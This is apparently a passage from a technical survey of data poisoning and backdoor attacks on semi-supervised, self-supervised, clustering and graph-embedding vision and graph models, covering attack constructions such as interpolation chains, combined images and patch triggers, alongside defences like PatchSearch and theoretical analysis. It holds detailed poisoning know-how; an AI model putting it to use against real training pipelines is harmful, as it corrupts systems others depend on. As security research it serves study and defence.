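Semi-supervised learning suits a victim who has a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. FixMatch, UDA and MixMatch, the leading methods of 2021, predict a label for each unlabelled picture and then, in effect, train on the confident predictions as if a person had supplied them. Labels therefore spread from the labelled pictures to similar ones, and from those to others.

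Carlini (2021), in *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, turned this spreading into an attack. The attacker chooses a target picture $x^*$ and a wrong label for it, say a truck that the model should call a bird. The attacker cannot attach the label directly, so they take a bird picture $x'$ from the victim's labelled data and add a series of unlabelled blends:

$$x_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,x'+\alpha\,x^*,\qquad 0\le\alpha\le 1.$$

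At $\alpha=0$ the blend is the bird, which the model soon learns to label correctly. The next blend looks almost the same, so the model labels it "bird" too and trains on that prediction. This makes "bird" the likely label for the blend after it, and the label spreads along the series in this way until it reaches the truck. In one run, the model learned the labelled picture after about ten passes through the data, and the wrong label reached the target around the 80th pass. A single blend placed near the boundary between the classes fails because the model gives it the correct label. Carlini compares the series to the bridges that attackers use against classical clustering.

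The best of eleven schemes for spacing the blends placed them three times as densely near the labelled picture as near the target. When there were too few near the target, the label typically spread only about nine tenths of the way there. Splitting the same number of blends among several paths worked less well than using one.

The table shows how many of eight attempts succeeded for two shares of poisoned data. The victim had 40 labelled pictures each for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of house numbers, and 1,000 for STL-10.

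| Method | CIFAR-10, 0.1% | CIFAR-10, 0.5% | SVHN, 0.1% | SVHN, 0.5% | STL-10, 0.1% | STL-10, 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 7 |
| UDA | 5 | 8 | 5 | 6 | – | – |
| FixMatch | 7 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

For CIFAR-10, 0.1% is about 50 pictures. The models kept their normal accuracy on other inputs.

Eight attempts is a small sample, so Carlini also trained 1,600 models with different pairs of pictures, using half the unlabelled data and a quarter of the training time. The attack succeeded in 51% of these runs. It worked about 85% of the time when the wrong label was "bird" or "cat", but only 25% for "horse". Almost every attempt failed on some pictures, and Carlini found no explanation for this.

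More accurate methods were easier to attack. The attack rarely succeeded against four older methods with an accuracy of about 60%, and it succeeded less often against the three newer ones when Carlini deliberately weakened them. A method that learns more from unlabelled data probably also learns more from the attacker's part of it. Extra labels sometimes make the attack less successful. When the number of labelled CIFAR-10 pictures rose from 40 to 4,000, successes against MixMatch fell from five in eight to one in eight, but successes against FixMatch stayed at seven in eight.

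The attacker has to know at least one picture in the victim's labelled set. When the attacker didn't know any and poisoned 1% of the data, about half of the attempts produced the chosen label. The other attempts still made the model mislabel the target. In those cases, a blend in the middle would by chance get a confident label of a third class, and that label then spread in both directions.

A defender can easily find simple blends, since any three of them lie on a straight line in pixel space. A search for such lines took less than ten minutes. But an attacker can make the blends with an image generator, which produces more natural intermediate pictures. This version of the attack succeeded in nine of ten attempts with 1% of the data poisoned.

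Carlini's main defence looks at the training process instead of the pictures. After every pass through the data, the defender records how the model's prediction for each unlabelled picture has changed. If picture $v$ takes its label from picture $u$, then $v$'s prediction should change in the same way as $u$'s did one pass earlier. The defender measures this by

$$\big\lVert \mu_u^{(0,K-2)}-\mu_v^{(1,K-1)}\big\rVert_2^2 ,$$

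where $\mu$ lists a picture's changes over the passes in brackets, followed by its last prediction, and $K$ is the number of passes. A small value means that $v$ follows $u$ closely. The defender averages the five smallest values for each picture. Ordinary pictures take their labels from many others at once and averaged about 0.02 in a typical run, while every poisoned picture scored below 0.0002.

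The measure separated poisoned from ordinary pictures perfectly in all the tasks Carlini tried. When an attack had failed to change the target's label, the defence still caught all the poisoned pictures but also removed 0.1% of the ordinary ones. The victim has to train twice, once to find the poisoned pictures and once without them. None of the tested attacks was designed to evade this defence, and Carlini expects future ones to evade it.

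### Joining two pictures in one

An attacker can poison contrastive learning, which uses no labels, by exploiting its random crops. In *PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022), the attacker places the target picture beside or above a picture of the wrong class and releases the two as a single image. If the target is a stop sign and the other picture is a speed-limit sign, a small crop can fall entirely within either half. The two crops that the encoder has to match may therefore show different signs, and training makes their features more similar. If the victim later trains a traffic-sign classifier on these features, it is likely to mistake this stop sign for a speed-limit sign, even if the classifier's training data are clean and correctly labelled.

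The attacker needs some pictures of the wrong class, 50 in the main experiments, but no knowledge of the victim's data, network or loss. With 500 combined images added to CIFAR-10 (1% of the dataset), the attack succeeded in 80% of trials when the victim's classifier sorted STL-10 photographs, 90% when it detected face masks and 50% when it classified satellite images. Carlini's blends, applied to the same problem, succeeded in 50%, 60% and 20% of trials, respectively. Each success rate comes from only ten trials. The combined images raised the average cosine similarity between the target's features and those of the wrong class from 0.18 to 0.69, and accuracy on other pictures mostly changed by no more than one percentage point.

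In a test on all of ImageNet, the attack succeeded in 70% of trials. One percent of ImageNet is about 13,000 images, so altering even a small share of a large dataset can be a lot of work for an attacker.

The attack's success also depends on which wrong class the attacker is aiming for. It succeeded every time for most STL-10 classes but only 11% of the time for "dog", and the classifier recognized only half of the real dog pictures. It is hard to move a picture into a group that the encoder has barely formed. This fits Carlini's finding that better learning methods are easier to poison.

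Liu and colleagues tried several defences, all with serious drawbacks. Training without random crops reduced the attack's success rate from 80% to 10%, but STL-10 accuracy fell from 71.5% to 39.1%. Training 100 encoders, each on 500 random pictures, and taking a vote across their classifiers stopped the attack completely, but accuracy fell to 43.1%. Running k-means on the raw pixels and deleting the tightest clusters removed the combined images, but this failed when the attacker cropped the two halves slightly before joining them. Further training on clean pictures reduced the attack's success without lowering accuracy, but the victim needs a large set of pictures that someone has checked.

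### Triggers that form their own group

Unlike PoisonedEncoder, which affects inputs the attacker has chosen in advance, a backdoor works on any input that carries the trigger. Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, pasted a small coloured square onto half of the training pictures of one class, such as Rottweilers. About 650 pictures were altered, or 0.5% of a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The attacker has to know which pictures show Rottweilers, but the victim trains the encoder without labels and then fits a linear probe to clean, labelled pictures.

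The table shows how many of 4,950 test pictures from other classes the probe assigned to the attacker's class when the pictures carried the square. Each count is an average over ten classes.

| Training method | Unpoisoned encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 |
| MAE | 13 | 82 |

The first three methods match two views of a picture, and the backdoor works on all of them. The attack hardly affects Jigsaw and RotNet, which learn by reordering pieces of a picture and by guessing its rotation, but their features are much poorer. MAE, which fills in hidden patches, also resists the attack well. However, Saha and colleagues retrained the whole MAE network on labelled pictures instead of freezing it, which may account for part of the difference.

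They think the square works as a shortcut because it looks nearly the same in both views. The encoder learns to detect the square and associates it with the only class in which it appears. To test this, they put the square in just one of the two views, and the count for MoCo v2 dropped from 461 to 52. PoisonedEncoder, by contrast, needs its two views to show different things.

Pasting the same square onto random pictures is an inefficient way to do general damage. When Saha and colleagues marked 5% of the pictures at random, MoCo v2's accuracy on test pictures with the square fell from 46.6% to 41.7%. Marking a tenth as many pictures, all from one class, lowered it by nearly as much (from 47.0% to 42.5%) and made the model assign many of the misclassified pictures to a class the attacker chose. Accuracy on pictures without the square hardly changed in either case. With only about 60 marked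 pictures (0.05%), the backdoor had almost no effect.

Their defence trains a new encoder to imitate the poisoned one on clean pictures, so the new encoder is never trained on the square. They tested it on a stronger attack with 1% of the pictures marked. With a quarter of the original dataset as clean pictures, the defence cut the errors from 1,683 to 38, but ordinary accuracy fell from 50.1% to 44.6%. With only 5% of the dataset, accuracy was 32.1%.

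PatchSearch, which Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, designed to work without clean data, looks for the group that the trigger creates:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and divide the pictures into 1,000 clusters with k-means.
2. In a given picture, find the small patch that contributes most to its cluster assignment.
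3. Paste the patch onto 1,000 other pictures and count how many move to the first picture's cluster. An ordinary patch moves few of them and a trigger moves many.
4. Score two random pictures per cluster, drop the quarter of the clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until no clusters are left.
5. Train a small classifier to recognize the 20 highest-scoring patches, delete every picture in which it finds one, and train the final encoder on the rest.

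In a test where the victim used BYOL and 0.5% of the dataset was poisoned, PatchSearch deleted about 1,100 of the 127,000 pictures, including 98% of the poisoned ones. The number of pictures wrongly assigned to the attacker's class fell from 2,080 to 33, compared with 25 for an encoder that was never poisoned. When Tejankar and colleagues ran PatchSearch on clean data, it deleted about 5% of the pictures, which slightly reduced accuracy.

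PatchSearch works only if the backdoor is strong enough to form a recognizable group. It could not find the poisoned pictures with a small MoCo v2 encoder, even though that encoder still wrongly assigned about 700 pictures to the attacker's class. The defenders had to search with a larger, more easily poisoned model instead. The method also assumes that the trigger is a patch smaller than the objects in the pictures, which would be false if an attacker spread a faint pattern over the whole picture.

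A simpler defence pastes random pieces of other pictures into the training views, which discourages the encoder from relying on any one small region. With MoCo v3, this reduced errors from 1,709 to 242 and raised ordinary accuracy from 70.6% to 75.6%. Pasting in black boxes instead had almost no effect. Combined with PatchSearch, the defence left 19 errors, about as many as an unpoisoned encoder makes.

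*DEFUSE* (2026) instead checks inputs after training, for a user who has a finished encoder but knows nothing about its training data. It uses public image generators to reconstruct an image from the encoder's feature vector, then compares the content of that image with the input. If a trigger has caused the encoder to place a photograph of a truck among those of Rottweilers, the reconstruction should look more like a dog than a truck. This method protects one decision at a time and doesn't remove the backdoor from the encoder.

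### Backdoors in learned clusters

Deep contrastive clustering trains an encoder and sorts the pictures into clusters at the same time. The model has to match the features of two views of a picture and also assign both views to the same cluster. Zhou, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* that this strengthens a backdoor, because the trigger first draws the features of marked pictures together and the cluster assignments then reinforce the new group.

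In their threat model, the attacker has no labels and can change a small part of the training pictures, but not the network, loss or training procedure. The main experiments assume a stronger attacker, who knows the classes and gives each one its own coloured square. The model is then tested on pictures that carry the square of a different class. This attacker also marks 5% to 20% of the pictures, at least ten times the share that Saha and colleagues needed.

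The table gives the adjusted Rand index for pictures with a mismatched square. Like adjusted mutual information, this index is about 0 for chance agreement. Perfect agreement with the real classes scores 100.

| Dataset | Unpoisoned model | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-10 | 81.8 | 75.3 | 51.7 | 32.6 |
| ImageNet-Dogs | 23.0 | 10.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| STL-10 | 59.6 | 5.6 | 17.6 | 11.2 |

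On pictures without a square, the poisoned models scored within 4 points of the unpoisoned ones on this index. The damage is partly targeted, because it appears only when the trigger is present, and partly general, because it then breaks up the whole grouping.

Zhou and colleagues also report clustering accuracy, which fell to 8.4% on STL-10. This measure usually matches clusters to classes in the way that gives the highest score, so with ten clusters and ten classes it cannot fall below 10%. They may instead have kept the matching from the clean pictures. In that case, groups of pictures that moved to another cluster but stayed together also count as errors, and the Rand index better measures how much structure the model lost.

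Marking only one class did less harm. On ImageNet-10, accuracy was 80.5% for pictures with the square and 89.3% for those without. Four other kinds of trigger, including blended images and slight warping, lowered accuracy by only 3 to 6 points, compared with 15 for the squares. The attack also worked on three other clustering models, although the most resistant was still 70.9% accurate on triggered pictures.

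As a defence, Zhou and colleagues retrain the poisoned model to imitate a clean one, using a tenth of the data that has been checked. This raised the index on triggered ImageNet-10 pictures from 51.7 to 74.8. However, the clean model must be trained without poisoned pictures, and a victim who already has such a model could use it instead.

### False links in graphs

A graph records each node's neighbours explicitly. In a social network, for example, the nodes are accounts, and an attacker can give an account false neighbours by creating fake profiles that follow it. Node embedding methods turn each node into a feature vector without using labels. A matrix $A$ represents the graph, with a 1 for each linked pair of nodes and a 0 for every other pair. The attacker adds or removes links by flipping entries of $A$.

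Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Node Embeddings via Graph Poisoning*, studied methods based on random walks. DeepWalk, the best known, follows many random paths through the graph and gives similar vectors to nodes that often occur close together on a path. An attacker who can flip $f$ links wants to solve

$$\max_{\hat A}\;\mathcal{L}(\hat A,Z^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z^*=\arg\min_Z\mathcal{L}(\hat A,Z),\quad \lVert\hat A-A\rVert_0=2f,$$

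where $\mathcal{L}$ is DeepWalk's loss and $Z^*$ contains the vectors that it learns from the altered graph $\hat A$. Each flip changes two entries, hence the factor of 2. Solved directly, this would mean new random walks and a new training run for every combination of flips.

A mathematical result about DeepWalk offers a way around this. Under certain assumptions, DeepWalk approximates a matrix that records how often nodes occur together, using $K$ numbers per node. The lowest loss it can reach is then the part of the matrix that does not fit into $K$ numbers:

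$$\mathcal{L}=\Big(\sum_{p=K+1}^{|V|}\sigma_p^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $|V|$ is the number of nodes and $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the matrix's singular values, which measure how much each independent pattern contributes. The attacker therefore looks for flips that make the graph harder to summarize. The singular values depend on a set of eigenvalues $\lambda_y$ of the graph, and flipping the link between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes each of these by approximately

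$$\Delta\lambda_y=\pm\big(2u_{yi}u_{yj}-\lambda_y(u_{yi}^2+u_{yj}^2)\big),$$

with a plus for adding a link and a minus for removing one. Here $u_{yi}$ is node $i$'s entry in the matching eigenvector. The attacker can score a flip with a little arithmetic instead of a training run, and picks the $f$ best from nearly all existing links and a random sample of missing ones. Computing the eigenvalue changes took a few seconds on the test graphs.

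Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) report on their conference poster that 500 flips lowered the scores of three random-walk methods by 9.7 to 11.5 points. The same flips lowered the score of a graph convolutional network, which learns from some labelled nodes, by 8.6 points, although they were not chosen to target that network. With 250 flips, its score fell by only 2.2 points.

These figures measure general loss of quality. To target a single node, the attacker replaces the outer loss with one that depends on that node's vector. *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* (2018) makes the same distinction for models that predict missing links, and uses one optimization framework for attacks on chosen predictions and attacks on overall performance. It finds that links altered to attack one embedding method can also work against others.

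Contrastive learning also works on graphs. The victim makes two views of the graph by randomly removing links or hiding features, then trains an encoder to give each node similar vectors in both. *Unsupervised Graph Poisoning Attack via Contrastive Loss Back-propagation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced CLGA, an attack that adds or removes links to raise the contrastive loss, whereas Contrastive Poisoning lowers it. CLGA makes the graph harder to learn, so even a fully trained encoder produces poor vectors.

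CLGA computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every possible link. Removing an existing link with a negative gradient should raise the loss, as should adding a missing link with a positive gradient. Among these links, the attacker flips those with the gradients largest in magnitude. On three datasets, CLGA did more damage than earlier label-free attacks and about as much as some that use labels, whether the victim classified nodes or predicted links.

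The random views make these gradients unreliable. The effect of a link depends on which other links survive in a view, so its gradient varies from one pair of views to the next. If a link's gradient is +3 in half of all views and −1 in the other half, the average is +1, but any single measurement is off by 2. Averaging 100 measurements reduces the typical error to 0.2 but takes 100 times as long. Choosing the links with the largest values makes the problem worse, because a graph with 3,000 nodes has about 4.5 million possible links, and a few useless ones will rank near the top by luck.

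Some random changes, such as deleting whole nodes, have no usable gradient, so CLGA measures a link's effect on the altered views instead of on the original graph. The two effects can differ systematically, which causes a second error that averaging cannot remove.

Peng and Xu (2026), in *Unsupervised graph poisoning via augmentation-free cluster contrast*, therefore cluster the nodes of the original graph instead of using random views, and use the clusters in place of labels. The attacker then adds or removes links to make the nodes within each cluster less alike and to move them away from the cluster's prototype, a vector that represents the whole cluster. To save time, the attacker changes several links at once, chosen from separate parts of the graph's structure so that the changes interfere little with each other. Peng and Xu report that this attack does more damage than earlier label-free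 attacks in a range of settings.

Like *Unlearnable Clusters*, the method relies on the clusters resembling the classes the victim will eventually care about. If they don't, the attacker may exhaust the budget breaking up groups that nobody uses. The aim is again a general loss of quality. Defences are less developed for graphs than for images. Bojchevski and Günnemann leave them out of scope, and *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods* leaves them to future work.

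## What the attacks assume about the geometry of the data

The label-free attacks rely on assumptions about where pictures lie in feature space and how the noise moves them:

- The groups that form naturally in the data match the labels the victim will want.
- The surrogate model forms much the same groups as the victim's model.
- The victim's model can learn the noise more easily than the content of the pictures.
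- The noise survives the cropping and recolouring that the victim applies during training.
- Clean pictures end up far from poisoned ones in feature space.

An attack doesn't have to depend on all of these assumptions. The UC attack depends directly on the first two, while Contrastive Poisoning never forms clusters and doesn't need the first.

### An example with two coordinates

Suppose two numbers describe each picture, and the pictures are split evenly between two classes. The first number measures content and averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1 in each class. The second averages 0 in both classes, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so it doesn't help tell them apart. A classifier that uses the sign of the first number gets 84.1% of pictures right.

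The attacker now adds 0.5 to the second number in the first class and subtracts 0.5 in the second. The victim fits a classifier by linear discriminant analysis, a standard method that weights each uncorrelated coordinate by the difference between the class means divided by the variance within a class:

$$w=\Big(\frac{2}{1},\ \frac{1}{0.01}\Big)=(2,100)\propto(1,50).$$

The classifier therefore adds the first number to 50 times the second and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. On poisoned pictures the sum averages ±26 with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{26}$, about 5.1, so the classifier makes almost no training errors. On clean pictures the sum averages only ±1 with the same standard deviation, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(1/\sqrt{26})$, or about 57.8%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

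The result depends on how clear each signal is. If the class means lie $a$ standard deviations from zero in the content coordinate and $b$ in the noise coordinate, clean accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{a^2}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}\right).$$

Here $a=1$ and $b=5$. If the content were clearer, with $a=3$, the same noise would lower accuracy only from 99.9% to 93.9%.

A victim who refits the classifier on clean labelled pictures gets back to 84.1% accuracy, because the attacker never changed the first number. But if the victim has trained an encoder that outputs only the weighted sum, a linear probe on that sum cannot do better than 57.8%, even with clean training examples. Contrastive Poisoning does this second, more lasting kind of damage.

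### When labels cut across the clusters

In the example, the attacker's groups are the victim's classes. Suppose instead that the victim classifies photographs as indoor or outdoor, and that each of the attacker's groups contains equal numbers of both. The second number is then +0.5 for half the pictures in each new class and −0.5 for the other half. It averages 0 in both classes, so linear discriminant analysis gives it no weight. If a third number distinguishes the settings as clearly as the first distinguishes the objects, the victim classifies 84.1% of clean pictures correctly.

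Real labels usually partly agree with the clusters. If the noise matches the victim's label for 90% of pictures, and the mismatches are unrelated to content, the class means in the noise coordinate shrink to ±0.4 and the variance grows from 0.01 to 0.10. The weight drops from 50 to 4, and clean accuracy is 82.3%. Even a 1% mismatch rate raises accuracy from 57.8% to 64.7%.

However, linear discriminant analysis is unusually sensitive to such exceptions. The best possible classifier for the poisoned data would use the sign of the noise as one strong cue, and with 10% mismatches it would classify about 74% of clean pictures correctly. Imperfect clusters can therefore still hurt a flexible model badly.

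According to *Unlearnable Clusters*, the noise works as long as the clusters cover most of the concepts in a dataset. The paper's tests with merged breeds and different numbers of clusters support this only for labels based on kinds of animal.

The second assumption can fail even when the first holds, because the victim's network may group pictures by different cues than the surrogate does. CLIP was usually the better surrogate for UC, but with an EfficientNet victim and photographs of cars, the ImageNet surrogate led to lower clean test accuracy (13.92%) than CLIP (15.33%).

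Other attacks' noise also weakens when the victim network differs greatly from the one used to generate the noise. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested several attacks whose noise was generated with a ResNet-18. The noise from *Transferable Unlearnable Examples* left a ResNet-18 victim with 11.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a vision transformer with 35.54%. A simple three-layer network without convolutions reached 56.55%, compared with 62.12% when trained on clean data.

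These comparisons measure the final damage, not how closely the two models' groups agree. A more direct test would cluster the same clean pictures with both models, compute the adjusted mutual information between the two groupings, and check whether the attack weakens as that score falls.

### Which is easier to learn, the noise or the picture?

What counts as "easier" depends on the network. In autoregressive noise, for example, each pixel value follows from its neighbours by a fixed rule. A convolutional network can pick up such a rule quickly because it looks at small patches of neighbouring pixels. In tests by Zhu and colleagues, this noise cut ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.45% to 17.41%, but the three-layer network scored 62.02%, almost exactly its score on clean data.

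A low final score also doesn't prove that the network never learned the content. Sandoval-Segura, Singla and colleagues (*What Can We Learn from Unlearnable Datasets?*, 2023) trained classifiers on eleven kinds of altered CIFAR-10 data and saved a copy of each network after every pass through the data. They froze each copy's features and fitted a new final layer on 5,000 clean labelled pictures. As a baseline, features from a network with random weights gave 35.97% accuracy.

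| Noise used in training | Best accuracy with a new final layer |
|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning | 69.99 |
| Random pattern for each class | 66.79 |
| Autoregressive | 58.73 |
| Error-minimizing, sample-wise | 39.56 |
| Error-minimizing, class-wise | 34.09 |

Six of the eleven beat the random network by more than 10 points. With autoregressive noise and random class patterns, the features were best early in training and then got worse. The network apparently learned some of the content first and lost it later as it came to rely on the noise. The usual explanation of error-minimizing noise suggests the opposite order. That explanation fits error-minimizing noise itself better, since the features learned from it were hardly more useful than random ones.

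These victims were trained with labels. The equivalent test for contrastive learning would be to fit a linear probe to copies of the encoder saved throughout training. If the early copies were much better than the last one, the noise would be harder to learn than the 44.9% figure implies.

### Noise that survives augmentation

In the two-coordinate example, an augmentation that shrinks the added shift from 0.5 to 0.1 without changing the natural variation gives $b=1$. Clean accuracy rises from 57.8% to 76.0%, so an augmentation can undo most of the attack's effect without removing the shift entirely.

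Greyscale pictures are a real case of this. In tests reported in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, error-minimizing noise held the victim's accuracy to 24.82% when the victim flipped and cropped the pictures. When the victim also converted them to greyscale, accuracy was 89.15%, about the same as with clean pictures treated the same way. Noise designed with a linear classifier still worked after the conversion, holding accuracy to 17.01%.

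Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can account for strong augmentations without using a contrastive loss. They generated error-minimizing noise but applied contrastive learning's crops and colour changes while training the surrogate classifier. Standard error-minimizing noise has almost no effect on SimCLR, but the new version lowered SimCLR's accuracy by 38.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 50.3 on CIFAR-100.

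They explain this by an overlap between the two training objectives. When they trained an ordinary classifier with these augmentations, its InfoNCE loss fell along with its classification loss, although it was not trained to reduce the InfoNCE loss. A classifier that gives every view of a dog the label "dog" has to give those views similar features, so noise that helps with one task can also help with the other. The attacker needs labels for this version, so it is not label-free, but it does support the assumption about augmentation.

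### Contrastive learning as clustering on a graph

HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, give a mathematical account of why contrastive learning finds groups. They define a graph whose nodes are all the views that any possible picture could produce. The link between views $x$ and $x'$ has the weight

$$w_{xx'}=\mathbb{E}_{\bar x}\big[\mathcal{A}(x\mid\bar x)\,\mathcal{A}(x'\mid\bar x)\big],$$

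which is the probability of drawing a random picture $\bar x$ and getting these two views from it. Two bulldogs that look very different may have no view in common, but a chain of intermediate bulldogs can connect them. A chain from a bulldog to a truck is very unlikely.

Spectral clustering is a classical way to find groups in a graph like this. It scales each weight by the total weights $w_x$ and $w_{x'}$ of the two nodes, puts the results in a matrix $\bar A$, and uses the matrix's leading eigenvectors as features. Nodes in the same well-connected group get similar features. The matrix here is far too large to write down, but the best approximation of $\bar A$ by a product $FF^\top$ with $k$ columns in $F$ contains the same eigenvectors. HaoChen and colleagues write row $x$ of $F$ as $\sqrt{w_x}\,f(x)$, where $f$ is an encoder, and expand the squared error:

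$$\lVert\bar A-FF^\top\rVert_F^2=\text{const}-2\,\mathbb{E}_{x,x^+}\big[f(x)^\top f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb{E}_{x,x^-}\big[\big(f(x)^\top f(x^-)\big)^2\big].$$

The right-hand side is a contrastive loss. Its first non-constant term rewards agreement between two views of the same image, $x$ and $x^+$, and its second penalizes similarity between independent views, $x$ and $x^-$. An encoder that minimizes this loss has learned the eigenvectors, up to a transformation that a linear probe can undo. The loss is closely related to InfoNCE, though not identical, and the two performed similarly in experiments.

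Two quantities then limit the error of a linear probe. The first, $\alpha$, is the error rate of the best classifier that has to name a picture's class from a single view. It is small when views from different classes rarely coincide. The second measures how well the groups hold together. For a set of views $S$, the conductance

$$\phi(S)=1-\frac{\text{weight of the links inside }S}{\text{weight of all links from }S}$$

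is the share of its link weight that leads outside. Cut the graph into $i$ parts as cleanly as possible, and let $\rho_i$ be the highest conductance among the parts. With $k$ features and at most $k/2$ classes, the probe's error is at most of the order

$$\frac{\alpha}{\rho_{\lfloor k/2\rfloor}^{2}},$$

leaving out constants and logarithms. If $\alpha=0.0001$ and $\rho=0.1$, this is 1%. If $\rho$ falls to 0.01, it is 100% and guarantees nothing.

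HaoChen and colleagues do not discuss poisoning, but their theorem suggests how an attack could corrupt the graph. Suppose each picture carries its own noise, and the noise survives every augmentation. Then no two pictures can share a view, so each picture's views form a separate component of the graph. CIFAR-10 would have 50,000 components, while the encoder would have only a few hundred features. These components can be divided into $k/2$ parts without cutting a link, so $\rho$ is zero and the theorem no longer gives a guarantee. Nothing in the graph connects one picture of a dog to another, so the encoder need not place them near each other. $\alpha$ does not increase, because the noise identifies the picture and therefore its class.

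A pattern shared by a cluster cuts fewer links, so pictures in the same cluster can still share views. If the clusters also match the classes, the theorem guarantees good features for data that carry the noise, and the harm has to come from the difference between poisoned and clean pictures. This fits the weaker effect of class-wise noise on SimCLR. PoisonedEncoder instead joins two signs in one image, which adds links between classes and raises $\alpha$.

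The theorem's guarantee also depends on which labels the victim chooses. Classes can be any combination of well-connected groups, so merging spaniels and terriers doesn't weaken the guarantee. But a tight crop of a dog's face doesn't show whether the dog is indoors or outdoors, so $\alpha$ is large for indoor and outdoor labels, and the guarantee is weak even when the data isn't poisoned.

The theorem gives an upper limit on the error. That limit can become too high to be useful while the actual error stays low, so the theorem does not predict damage. The graph also covers all possible pictures, but two pictures in a real training set almost never share a view, so the theory relies on the network to extend what it learns from the sample to the rest. Sample-wise noise exists only for the pictures in the sample, so it is unclear what the complete poisoned graph would look like.

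### Linear separability and its exceptions

The best-known explanation of why the noise works comes from attacks that use labels. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) separated the noise of five attacks from the pictures and gave each noise pattern the label of its picture. A linear model could fit 91.5% of the patterns from one attack and 100% from the other four, but only 49.9% of the clean pictures. They concluded that the noise is a shortcut so simple that a network tends to learn it instead of the pictures' content.

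They then tested the idea by making separable noise directly. Their method assigns each class a corner of a high-dimensional cube, draws random points around it, and turns the points into faint image patterns. This takes seconds for ImageNet, compared with dozens of hours for earlier attacks, and the results were about as damaging. Separable noise is therefore enough to defeat an ordinary classifier. Theorems in *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples* (2023) imply that a linear network can fit an entire dataset of poisoned images, not just the added noise.

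Autoregressive noise shows that separability isn't necessary. The table combines CIFAR-10 results from several teams, all in percentages. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fitted the linear models, and Wang and colleagues tested SimCLR. The accuracies for supervised victims come from Zhu and colleagues, except the one for separable noise, which comes from *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*.

| Noise | Linear model's fit to the noise | Supervised ResNet-18 | SimCLR |
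|---|---|---|---|
| Separable noise, Yu and colleagues | 100 | 23.9 | 90.6 |
| Error-minimizing | 100 | 24.2 | 89.0 |
| Adversarial poisoning | 100 | 11.2 | 48.4 |
| Autoregressive | 39.6 | 17.4 | 88.8 |

A linear model fits autoregressive noise less accurately than it fits clean images, for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report 53.9% accuracy. Even so, a ResNet-18 trained on images with this noise added performs very poorly on clean test images.

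When a victim trains without labels, the harm from poisoning seems to depend on something other than whether the noise is separable by class. Perfectly separable noise leaves SimCLR almost unharmed. The sample-wise noise that He and colleagues designed to damage SimCLR lowers its accuracy without being separable by class. Their class-wise noise also lowers its accuracy, and is separable only because each class has one pattern.

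Zhu and colleagues also object that a linear classifier trained on poisoned pictures still gets over 30% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures right, while a deep network falls to about 10%. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a linear classifier does poorly on CIFAR-10 even without poisoning and has less accuracy to lose. Their other objection is that adversarial poisoning, like autoregressive noise, has poor linear separability. Two earlier teams found the noise from adversarial poisoning almost perfectly separable, so this objection may apply to the noise and pictures together but not to the noise alone.

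*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* explains unlearnable examples by their effect on the trained network rather than by the noise itself. It proposes that they make a deep network behave more like a linear one, which is too simple to recognize objects such as dogs. To measure this, Liu, Chen and Zhang made small, single-step changes to test pictures in the direction that most increases the network's error. Such changes work best on networks that respond almost linearly. When 90% of the training data was poisoned, a change of 1/255 per pixel lowered accuracy from 74.81% to 19.6%. For a network trained only on the clean 10%, the same change lowered accuracy from 68.78% to 48.56%.

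The extra loss appeared for all eight kinds of noise they tested, including autoregressive noise, so a network may become more linear even when the noise isn't separable. But the loss could also be large because the network relies on faint pixel patterns. Such a network will fail when someone changes those patterns slightly, whether or not it responds linearly, so this test can't be used to distinguish the two causes.

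The same project tested whether networks trained on poisoned pictures classify by the noise. It added noise from random training pictures to clean test pictures and counted how often the network gave the label that went with the noise. The rate was 99.52% for autoregressive noise and 96.36% for the project's own noise, so those networks had learned to classify almost entirely by the noise pattern. The rate was only about 18% for a version of error-minimizing noise designed to resist stronger defences, but that noise still reduced clean test accuracy to 23.24%. A network can evidently fail on clean pictures without using the noise as a simple marker of the class.

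### Feature gaps and mutual information

The last assumption on the list, that clean and poisoned features end up far apart, can also explain by itself why an attack works. In the two-coordinate example, clean pictures lie five standard deviations from both poisoned groups along the noise coordinate. A classifier can separate the poisoned groups perfectly and still place its boundary badly for the clean pictures between them. Wang and colleagues make the same argument about a linear probe trained only on poisoned features.

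Their alignment and uniformity gaps, which correlate strongly with SimCLR's loss of accuracy, measure this distance indirectly. Making the noise robust to stronger augmentations widened the alignment gap from 0.05 to 0.27 and the uniformity gap from 0.03 to 0.34. The gaps are more useful for diagnosing the failure than for identifying its cause, because they are measured on an encoder that has already learned poor representations. The alignment gap at least suggests a mechanism, since noise shared by two views can satisfy the alignment part of the loss. It therefore explains the failure of contrastive learning better than separability does.

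The distance matters less to a victim who fits the probe on clean labelled pictures, as the conflicting results for adversarial poisoning suggest.

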